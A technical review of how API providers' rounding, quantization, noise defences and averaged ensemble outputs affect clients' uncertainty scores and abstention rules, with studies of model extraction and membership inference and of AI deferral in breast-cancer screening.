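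Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing softmax at 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Both require the logits. A client with an unrounded 32-bit probability vector can instead add up all the probabilities except the top one. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1, so this sum can still rank images whose top probability is exactly 1. It also works if the service rounds to a fixed number of significant digits, but not if it rounds to a fixed number of decimal places, because the small probabilities then all become 0.

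A client that tried MSP on rounded scores might wrongly conclude that it was a poor method. In the same benchmark, with 64-bit scores, MSP or a version of it averaged over 50 randomised passes was the best or nearly the best method on almost every kind of test except images from new classes.

### Networks run at low precision

Providers also save money by quantization, which means storing a network's weights, and often its intermediate results, as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Unlike a service that rounds its output, a quantized network can return scores with many decimals and hardly any ties. These scores differ slightly from the original network's, which could make a detector better or worse.

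In the largest study, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can either improve or worsen OOD detection. They applied 16 quantization methods to 10 vision-language models and scored OOD inputs with MSP, energy, entropy and three newer methods. Some 8-bit versions of two models had slightly higher AUROCs than the originals. The researchers attribute such gains to rounding errors that mask fine detail in the features but leave the broad structure, which is more robust. However, their main OOD comparison covers only the 8-bit versions they count as successful. Across about 466,000 results, OOD detection performance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.994, so a quantized model that has lost accuracy is probably also worse at detecting OOD inputs.

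*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested LLaMA-7B at three numerical precisions and found that 16-bit precision largely preserved OOD detection, while 8-bit precision degraded it. The test covered only one model and one in-distribution dataset.

An abstention threshold can stop working as intended even when the model's answers stay the same. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns that a quantized model may keep its top answer while the scores used for abstention change, and finds that the best data for tuning the quantization depend on which scores the user needs to preserve. Resetting the threshold helps, but the model may still answer fewer questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), recalibration adapted to each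 quantized model's scores, but coverage was more sensitive, and at 4 bits Gemma-3-4B became less certain and declined more questions. A provider that switches to a cheaper version of a model without telling clients could therefore disrupt a client's abstention rule, and the client would notice only if it kept testing the rule on inputs with known answers.

The two kinds of rounding can also occur together. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) converted three OOD detectors to 8-bit integers for use on small devices, and all three got a little worse. The paper suggests this is partly because the detectors compute their scores from the network's outputs, which were also integers.

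Someone who holds the weights can even use quantization error to detect likely mistakes. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, had an 8-bit copy of a small language model answer multiple-choice questions and treated disagreement with a lower-precision copy as a sign that the answer might be wrong. Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as rounding them, so quantization seems to be just a convenient way to perturb the model. A client could try the same method with a service that offered one model at two precisions.

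### How many decimals hinder a copier

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested whether rounding stops model extraction. Their main attack solves equations. A logistic regression, the simplest kind of two-class model, computes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), where x is the list of d input values and w and β are the secret parameters. Rearranging gives

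log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

so each exact probability yields one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. For models with more classes the attack fits the parameters to the returned probabilities in a similar way.

Rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on this attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. At the time, the prediction service BigML returned five decimals and Amazon returned 16 significant digits, so neither rounded enough to matter. Results for decision trees varied more. The attack on trees uses the confidence value to recognise which branch an input has reached, and rounding makes different branches look the same. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on some trees, but on two others the attack remained fully effective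 until scores were rounded to two decimals.

Rounding can hurt an honest client more than this attacker because it distorts the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), most when the model is confident. An error of Δ in the probability p changes the log-odds by roughly Δ / (p(1 − p)). Rounding to two decimals allows an error of up to 0.005, which changes the log-odds by up to about 0.02 at p = 0.5 but about 0.5 at p = 0.99, and a returned value of 1.00 gives no usable equation. The attacker can pick inputs for which the model is unsure, but the client has to classify the photographs its users send, and a good classifier gives most of those a probability near 1.

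These were small models, though, and someone copying a model today is more likely to train a neural network on the returned vectors than to solve equations. When a very confident classifier returns 1.00 for one class and 0.00 for the rest, the copier learns only the label. Rounding to two decimals may therefore hinder distillation from a confident classifier quite well, because it removes the same information that the client's check needs.

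Even hiding the scores entirely mostly increases the number of queries needed to copy a model. Tramèr and colleagues copied multiclass logistic regressions from labels alone, with over 99.9% agreement, using 26,000 queries on average. With scores, they needed about a hundredth as many.

A provider could do less harm to OOD detection by rounding the lead instead of the probability. For the six photographs above, the leads to one decimal are 8.1, 6.9 and 5.5 for the familiar photographs and 5.4, 3.9 and 0.8 for the OOD ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. Near p = 0.5, where this attacker would want to work, the error in the lead is up to 0.05, which is coarser than with two-decimal probabilities. This is only arithmetic on a toy example, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real service.

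### Membership attacks that need only labels

Providers also round scores to hide which records were in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can infer this from predicted labels alone.

The simplest attack assumes that every correctly classified record was in the training data. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

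1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

which is well above chance if the model has overfitted. The new attacks add many queries about altered versions of the record. For images, one attack shifts or rotates the picture and counts how often the label changes, and another searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Training records tend to be further from the boundary between classes, so their labels survive larger changes. In a logistic regression, the distance to the boundary carries exactly the same information as the confidence score, and the attack relies on something similar being true of neural networks.

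The distance attack, which uses only the predicted labels, was nearly as accurate as an attack that used the full score vector. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time and the score-based attack 88.1%. On Texas, a set of hospital records, the figures were 80.3% and 84.0%. MemGuard, a defence that changes the scores but never the label, cut the score-based attack on Texas to 50.0%, the accuracy of random guessing, but left the label-only attack at 80.3%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect defences that reduce the precision or number of the scores to fail in the same way.

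Matching the score-based attack on CIFAR-10 took around 2,500 queries per image and cost roughly $0.25. The models had small training sets and were badly overfitted, as is usual in this research. The attacks' accuracies would be lower against a well-trained commercial model, so the comparison between the two kinds of attack is more informative than the percentages. In these tests, hiding or blurring the scores did little to protect privacy. Only strong regularisation and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record, consistently reduced the leak. Both defences lowered the model's accuracy unless it could start from features learned on other data.

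If a service returns only labels or heavily rounded scores, a client could borrow the method by sending several slightly shifted copies of each photograph and abstaining when the label keeps changing. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the method only to detect training records, so its value for OOD detection is an open question. It also multiplies the number of queries, and the provider might mistake a stream of near-duplicate images for an attack.

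### Noise calibrated to a target accuracy

*Caliber*, the defence by Wang and colleagues that sends noisy scores only to flagged accounts, perturbs the logits before softmax:

z'_k = z_k + ε_k, with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The same σ can be harmless to one model and ruinous to another, because some models produce much larger logits. *Caliber* therefore measures noise relative to S, the median gap between the two largest logits on a validation set. The relative noise is v = σ² / S², so at v = 1 the noise has a standard deviation equal to the typical gap. The provider then proceeds in three steps:

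1. Record S and the model's normal accuracy on the validation set.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates v to accuracy under noise.
3. Choose a target, such as 75% of normal accuracy, and use the curve to find the σ that produces it.

With a curve fitted to each model, the relative error between the resulting accuracy and its target averaged 1.1% for image classifiers, 1.4% for language models answering multiple-choice questions and 0.6% for a vision-language model. A provider can also share one curve among many models and measure only S for a new one. The average error on unseen models was then between 3.7% and 8.8%, depending on the task, though it was 11 to 13% for some Qwen language models.

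The noise makes copies of the model less accurate. Distilling an image classifier with 64.0% accuracy normally produced copies with 59.7 to 61.0% accuracy. When the provider aimed for 75% of normal accuracy, the copies reached only 49.3 to 51.5%. A target of 95% had almost no effect on the copies, so a provider that wants real protection has to heavily degrade its service to a flagged account.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to remove the noise. An attacker who sends the same input M times and averages the replies reduces the relative noise from v to v / M, and no other method has a better worst case. To reach a usable level v_use, the attacker therefore needs at least v / v_use queries for that input. In their experiment, 16 queries per image restored the copy almost completely. The provider can block this by fixing the noise for each input,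 so that repeated queries return identical scores, but the attacker can then send near-duplicates.

According to the paper, the bound covers only the recovery of one input's logits, not model extraction. Someone copying the model trains on thousands of different inputs, and the training averages out some of the noise. With one query per image, this averaging undid roughly 40% of the accuracy loss at the 75% target. It is not yet known how many queries extraction needs under this defence.

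### What a wrongly flagged client receives

*Caliber* encourages providers to flag accounts more readily, since wrongly flagged clients are no longer banned. Suppose one such client answers when MSP is at least 0.95. It sends a familiar photograph whose top logit leads the second by 6, giving an MSP of 0.998, and an OOD photograph with a lead of 2, giving an MSP of 0.881. For simplicity, assume the other classes' logits are too low to matter. The noise on the gap between the top two logits has a standard deviation of σ√2. The table below uses the σ values that *Caliber* chose for ResNet-20, a small classifier, on CIFAR-100, and its last three columns are calculated from the normal distribution.

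| Noise σ | ResNet-20's accuracy | Familiar photograph accepted | OOD photograph accepted | Familiar one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 64.8% | 99.9% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 1.44 | 59.6% | 93% | 33% | 92% |
| 2.50 | 49.8% | 81% | 48% | 76% |

At the mildest setting, the classifier loses less than two points of accuracy and the ranking is almost intact, but the rule now accepts the OOD photograph about one time in six. At σ = 2.50, the model keeps about 75% of its normal accuracy and the rule accepts the photograph nearly half the time. Raising the threshold would reject more OOD photographs, but also more familiar ones.

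The noise causes a further problem when there are many classes, because it doesn't average out inside the exponentials. The mean of exp(ε) is exp(σ²/2), which is about 23 at σ = 2.50. If a photograph's top logit leads each of 99 others by 10, its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9955. Multiplying the others' exponentials by 23 lowers the MSP to about 0.91, so under its rule the client would start to decline photographs that the model classifies confidently.

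MaxLogit and the energy score fail in the opposite direction, because the noise makes the least familiar inputs look more familiar. If an OOD photograph has 100 nearly equal logits, noise with σ = 2.50 raises the maximum by about 6.3 on average, which is the mean of the largest of 100 noise values. A photograph with one dominant logit gets no such boost on average.

At the 75% target, the noise also changed 42.6% of the predicted labels on CIFAR-100 and 39.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Among the fifth of inputs with the smallest gaps, it changed 72.8% and 59.8%. These are the inputs an abstention rule most needs to catch, and after the noise some of them will have a wrong label with a high score.

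Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clients who use the full scores notice the noise at much milder settings than clients who read only labels. They call for an appeal mechanism and say providers should not use the defence in safety-critical deployments. But a provider may not know which of its clients use the scores for safety checks.

The client can protect itself a little by keeping a few reference inputs with their original scores and resending them from time to time. A changed score would indicate noise or a new version of the model, and either is a reason to stop trusting the old threshold. Sending the same input twice in a row also exposes noise, unless the provider always adds the same noise to a given input.

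### What the defences count as usefulness

*Caliber* measures the harm to users by accuracy and by agreement with the clean model's labels. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, use accuracy and the distance between the original and altered score vectors. Neither paper reports OOD detection or the error rate at a given coverage, so neither shows how altered scores affect a client that abstains.

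Yang and colleagues train a second network, the purifier, to rewrite each score vector so that vectors for training records look like those for other records. Accuracy fell by less than 0.4% and the vectors moved by less than 5.5%, which they describe as negligible. A much smaller movement can harm an abstention rule. In a two-class model, rounding to two decimals moves a vector by at most 0.7% on the same measure, yet it lowered the AUROC from 1 to 0.83 in the example of six photographs.

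The purifier may be especially bad for OOD detection. It learns the typical patterns of scores on familiar data and pulls every score vector towards them, presumably including the unusual scores of an unfamiliar photograph. This would be a side effect, whereas some defences against copying are designed to give wrong answers to unfamiliar queries.

Both teams could have measured the error rate at a given coverage without new experiments. They had labelled test images and the scores from before and after the defence, so they could have sorted the images by MSP under each set of scores and counted the errors among the top 80%. Testing OOD detection would have required only an extra set of unfamiliar images.

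## Ensembles whose members' outputs are hidden

A provider that averages class probabilities over several models can return every average at full precision and still withhold the individual models' outputs. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that usually share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. The members make somewhat different mistakes, so their averaged probabilities tend to be better than those of a single member. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a way to measure uncertainty and recommended five members by default. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

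A service can run all five members on each photograph and send out only the average. The average looks to the client like one model's output and does not show how far the members agreed.

### Total entropy and its two parts

Let p^(m) be the probability vector of member m, and let p̄ be the average over all M members. The entropy of the average, or total entropy, splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m)) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p^(m) ‖ p̄)

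The first part is the members' average entropy, which measures how uncertain their individual predictions are. The second is their disagreement, measured as the average KL divergence of the members from p̄, which is zero when all members return the same probabilities. The split follows from KL(p^(m) ‖ p̄) = −Σ_k p_k^(m) log p̄_k − H(p^(m)), because averaging the first term on the right over the members gives H(p̄).

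Disagreement is also the mutual information between the choice of member and the predicted class. If someone picks a member at random and draws a class from its probabilities, the mutual information is how much knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the class.

Two members and two classes are enough to show what averaging removes:

| Members' outputs | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
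|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The client receives (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, and no formula applied to that vector can tell them apart. One would expect the first case from a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. In the second, each member is certain and one must be wrong, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a photograph. Researchers often treat the members' average entropy as a measure of ambiguity in the input (aleatoric uncertainty) and their disagreement as a measure of what the models have failed to learn (epistemic uncertainty).

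The client can still compute MSP, total entropy and GEN from the average. The total entropy is also an upper limit on the members' disagreement. If five members average 0.99 for cat, each must have given cat at least 0.95, because even if four gave it 1, the fifth would have to give it 0.95. A confident average therefore rules out serious disagreement. When the average is less confident, the client can't tell how much the members disagree, but a threshold on MSP would decline many of those inputs anyway.

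### Counting the members' votes

Suppose the service instead returns each member's label without any scores. The client can then compute the share of votes for each class and the entropy of those shares, known as vote entropy. With five members there are only seven ways for the votes to split:

| Split of five votes | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.500 |
| 3–2 | 0.673 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.950 |
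| 2–2–1 | 1.055 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.332 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.609 |

A two-class model allows only the first three. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that disagreement itself is limited to these values when every member puts all its probability on one class. Real members are rarely that certain, so disagreement normally varies continuously, while vote entropy can take only these values. The resulting ties restrict the client's choice of threshold, just as rounding does.

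Vote entropy can also be misleading, as these four photographs show. Each row lists the probability of "cat" from each of five members of a cat-or-dog classifier.

| Photograph | Members' probabilities of cat | Average | Total entropy | Disagreement | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.814 | 0.480 | 0.171 | 0 |
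| C | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.502 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.673 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

All five members vote for cat on photographs A and B, although two of them barely favour it on B. On C and D the votes split 3–2. The members' probabilities are nearly identical on C but far apart on D. A client given the average probabilities could easily tell A from B, but C and D would look about equally uncertain.

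In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) give some idea of how much detection worsens when a score responds only to conflicting labels. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and compared mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all members favour the same class. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 86.0% for mutual information and 76.2% for the other measure, with a similar gap on two further OOD sets. The second measure still depends on the members' probabilities when their labels conflict, so vote entropy could do worse. A client can also compute vote entropy from one language model's repeated answers, though these vary because of random token choices rather than separate training.

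### The experiments that established ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose as they added networks, so the ensemble became less confident about classes that were not in its training data.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the comparison that did most to establish the method. They tested ten-member ensembles against single networks and several other methods on data that had drifted from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature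 scaling, one of the rival methods, divides the logits by a constant fitted on familiar data.

| Data | ECE | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

The quartiles are taken over the distorted versions of each test set. A single network's confidence was typically off by more than ten percentage points, and the ensemble's by three or four. Most of the benefit came with the first five members. Ensembles also did best on newsgroup posts and on bacterial DNA. But on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was correct on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. When the researchers randomly replaced categories in advertising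 data, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097.

These results all concern the averaged prediction, so a client who receives only p̄ gets the full improvement in calibration. These experiments left open whether the client would gain more from the members' separate outputs.

### Does disagreement add information?

The usual argument for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs is that the training data constrain the members less on those inputs than on familiar ones, so their predictions should differ more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles of five members each. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' probabilities, was higher on shifted photographs, but the members were also individually less certain. Among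 photographs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost identical for familiar and shifted ones.

They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones in the quality of its probabilities, on both familiar and shifted data. The two approaches tended to improve the same predictions, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their networks without this benefit, so extra size does not always replace an ensemble. The 2022 study is weaker evidence about inputs from new classes, because its main shifted sets contain the same classes as the training data.

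Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested new classes. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD sets, including plants, textures and frames from colonoscopy videos. The table gives averages over the nine sets, in per cent, with iNaturalist shown separately.

| Score | What the client would need | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
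|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single model | One model's probabilities | 85.98 | 62.12 | 59.22 |
| Total entropy | Averaged probabilities | 88.21 | 57.97 | 57.19 |
| Average entropy | Every member's probabilities | 88.07 | 57.48 | 52.31 |
| Disagreement | Every member's probabilities | 83.46 | 78.84 | 90.05 |
| Average energy | Every member's logits | 90.16 | 43.38 | 40.14 |

Disagreement did worse than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that members must be confident to disagree strongly. If an unfamiliar photograph makes every member spread its probability over many classes, average entropy is high and disagreement can't be large. Disagreement among five members also can't exceed log 5, or 1.61, whereas total entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30. Disagreement was the best score only on ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool classifiers into confident predictions.

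The loss is larger for a client that receives only averaged probabilities (last row of the table). Its FPR95 with total entropy is 57.97%, 14.6 points worse than with average energy. Most of that gap comes from the missing logits, since an energy score computed from a single network's logits already gives an FPR95 of 47.71%.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that average entropy and disagreement rank ImageNet photographs in much the same order. The rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods they examined, each of which produces several predictions per input. Disagreement was often not the best score for detecting corrupted photographs. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) likewise concludes that the entropy split does not separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge.

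Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of networks in four sizes, treating the last three classes of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as unfamiliar. Larger networks detected those classes better, but disagreement between members shrank to about 20% of total entropy, and the members' average entropy was often a better detector than their disagreement.

Part of the shrinkage in disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose four members are certain of cat and the fifth gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1. Total entropy is 0.098, made up of 0.065 average entropy and only 0.033 disagreement, even though only one member has any doubt. Christensen and colleagues show that average entropy must exceed disagreement when confidence is high enough, and that adding members reduces the effect. They also describe the whole boundary between possible and impossible combinations, which is proved for two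 classes and conjectured for more. This explains the shrinkage better than it explains why disagreement detects less, because a small quantity can still rank inputs well.

Some recent results favour disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether a five-member ensemble for intensive-care patients could recognise newborns as unfamiliar, using hospital records from MIMIC-III. Mutual information had an AUROC of 75.2%, against 70.1% for MSP. The test used only one trained ensemble, so the difference has no error estimate. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), which tested an ordinary ensemble and a kind that needs fewer resources, describes mutual information as the more informative score for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs.

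Hofman and colleagues also recommend mutual information for OOD detection, but their main comparison includes only measures of disagreement and leaves out the entropy of the average. Ensemble members that share a training set can disagree only because of randomness in training, so they can't show how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which training randomness appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would make this limitation less serious.

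The evidence against relying on disagreement alone is stronger for large image classifiers, because Xia and Bouganis compared disagreement directly with the average on nine OOD datasets. Disagreement seems most useful when each member is confident about unfamiliar inputs, as on ImageNet-O. That may also be why it helped with the hospital records, but nobody seems to have checked.

A client that abstains only to avoid errors may not need to measure disagreement among the ensemble's members. Hofman and colleagues prove that a system minimises its average error over all levels of coverage by declining inputs in order of expected loss, highest first. If every wrong label counts equally, the ensemble's estimate of that loss is 1 − max_k p̄_k, which is one minus the MSP of the averaged vector. The proof assumes that the ensemble's probabilities reflect the real chance of error, and on unfamiliar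 data they often don't.

### Returning disagreement from the server

The provider can easily compute the members' disagreement. Running five members takes five times the computation and storage of one network, but the provider already does this to produce the average. It then only has to subtract the mean entropy of the members' outputs from the entropy of the average. For a 1,000-class model with five members, the client receives one number between 0 and 1.61 instead of 5,000 probabilities, or just a flag when the number passes a threshold.

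If the client also has the full averaged vector, it can compute the total entropy itself and subtract the disagreement to get the members' average entropy. For photographs C and D above, it would get 0.693 and 0, and could treat the two differently.

The provider could instead return the average energy, which did best in Xia and Bouganis's tests. If the provider also published exact probabilities, the average energy would leak less than a single model's energy score, because the averaged probabilities are not the softmax of the averaged logits. But when the members nearly agree, log p̄_k plus the average energy approximates the average logit of class k, so a provider worried about copying might prefer to release only a flag.

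A client that receives only a disagreement number can't choose the measure, because it can't convert that number into vote entropy, the variance of the members' probabilities or the average energy. The best measure depends on the inputs and on how the client uses the score. A client that receives only a flag also can't set its own threshold.

Clients need the provider to define "disagreement." Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define it as the sum of the members' divergences from their average, which for five members is five times the mutual information. An input with a mutual information of 0.2 would therefore score 1.0. Christensen and colleagues note that a small ensemble tends to underestimate the disagreement a very large one would show, so if the provider went from five members to ten, typical scores would probably rise, and a client with a fixed threshold would start declining more inputs.

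The provider might also replace the ensemble with a single network trained to imitate its average, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest when memory is limited. The client could receive much the same probabilities, but there would no longer be any members to compare.

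## Breast screening triage from a single score

When a classifier has only two outcomes, one probability can be enough to recover the whole probability vector. If a model gives a mammogram a 3% probability of cancer, the probability of no cancer is 97%, and a client can compute the MSP and the entropy from either figure. The client still lacks the logits and the features.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but in southern Sweden, for example, this finds cancer in only about five women per thousand. A model could save much of this work if it reliably identified which mammograms need two readers, one or none. Hospitals often can't retrain or alter a medical model, for regulatory and commercial reasons, so their rule for assigning readers has to use the score the model returns.

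### Learning when to defer from past cases

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system built for this situation. CoDoC uses the score from a finished diagnostic model to decide whether to accept the model's prediction or pass the image to clinicians, who then read it without the model. It also considers how often clinicians are right on images with similar scores, whereas a simple abstention rule would defer whenever the model is unsure. Deferring is pointless where clinicians do no better than the model.

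The rule comes from past cases with known outcomes:

1. For each case, record the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the truth, such as a biopsy result.
2. Fix the threshold θ above which the model reports disease.
3. Sort the cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician flagged it, and estimate how the scores are distributed in each group.
4. At every score, work out whether the clinician's decisions would improve on the model's, and defer where they would.

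The last step needs a definition of "improve". Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who are flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who are cleared. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the importance of sensitivity, leaving 1 − λ for specificity. Below θ the model clears everyone, so deferring changes the result only when the clinician flags someone. Above θ it changes the result only when the clinician clears someone. The gain from deferring at score z is therefore

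below θ: λ f(z, flagged | diseased) − (1 − λ) f(z, flagged | healthy)

above θ: (1 − λ) f(z, cleared | healthy) − λ f(z, cleared | diseased)

where f(z, flagged | diseased) is the density, among all diseased patients, of those with score z whom the clinician flagged, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

Suppose a hospital has past results for 1,000 women with cancer and 100,000 without, and sets λ at 0.5. These invented figures show four ranges of scores:

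| Score range | Model's verdict | What the clinician would change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | No cancer | Flag 1 of 2 cancers and 1,500 of 50,000 healthy women | +0.1 points | −1.5 points | Keep the model's verdict |
| Just below θ | No cancer | Flag 12 of 20 cancers and 60 of 2,000 healthy women | +1.2 points | −0.06 points | Defer |
| Just above θ | Cancer | Clear 3 of 10 cancers and 2,700 of 3,000 healthy women | −0.3 points | +2.7 points | Defer |
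| Very high | Cancer | Clear 60 of 600 cancers and 90 of 100 healthy women | −6.0 points | +0.09 points | Keep the model's verdict |

Cases with scores in a band around θ therefore go to clinicians. An earlier method searched directly for the band that did best on past cases, but when those cases include few cancers, many bands do equally well and some of them fail on new patients. CoDoC first smooths the four distributions by spreading each case over nearby scores, and it chooses the amount of smoothing using separate validation cases. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

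In use, the rule needs one score per image. Setting it up requires more cooperation, because the product supplies the scores but the hospital holds the clinicians' opinions and the patients' outcomes. The published code expects the average softmax score of an ensemble, which doesn't show how much the members disagreed.

### CoDoC's results on past screenings

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on stored images, using the decisions clinicians had made at the time. The largest breast test covered 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. When the usual two readers disagreed, a third could settle it. The table gives sensitivity and specificity as percentages, with CoDoC tuned to raise specificity. The tuberculosis row shows the product, of the five tested, that gained the most.

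| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, community centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, New York | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, Bangladesh | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

In the UK test, human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The New York result looks the most impressive, but it is based on about 30 cancers, so a single cancer changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

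CoDoC did not significantly improve on the model alone for two of the five tuberculosis products. To check for a better rule, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted them to the test data itself, which inflates the result. Even then, they found almost no improvement. Those two products were much better than the radiologists overall, and their scores didn't identify a group of patients for whom the radiologists were better. The X-rays might still contain information that would identify such a group, but a rule based only on the score couldn't use it.

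These simulations assume that clinicians read a deferred image as they would have without the model. In practice, they would know that the model had deferred it and might read it differently.

### Ten levels and one cut-off

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that tested a simpler rule on women attending screening in southwest Sweden. A commercial product, Transpara, gave each examination a continuous cancer risk score from 1 to 10 and assigned it to one of ten risk levels. Its calibration was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations at levels 1 to 9, and two read those at level 10.

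CoDoC sends clinicians the cases with mid-range scores, where they are likely to improve on the model, and no one reads the rest. In MASAI, by contrast, a radiologist read every mammogram, and a second reader also read those in the score range where cancer was most common, regardless of the model's confidence.

Radiologists still decided whom to recall, but they also saw the score while reading. At levels 8 to 10, they could switch on marks over suspicious areas after a first look. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would make readers less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert when scores were high.

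The distribution of cancers explains why the single cut-off worked. These are the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group:

| Level | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | Two |
| No score | 306 | 0 | 0 | Standard reading |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers found. These figures may slightly overstate how well the score identifies cancers, because they count only cancers found at screening, and images with low scores were read by one reader, who knew the score was low. Cancers missed at screening appear only in the follow-up.

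### Two years of follow-up

The full trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all of them. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which took longer to count because these are cancers diagnosed after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is scheduled. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that number.

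| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
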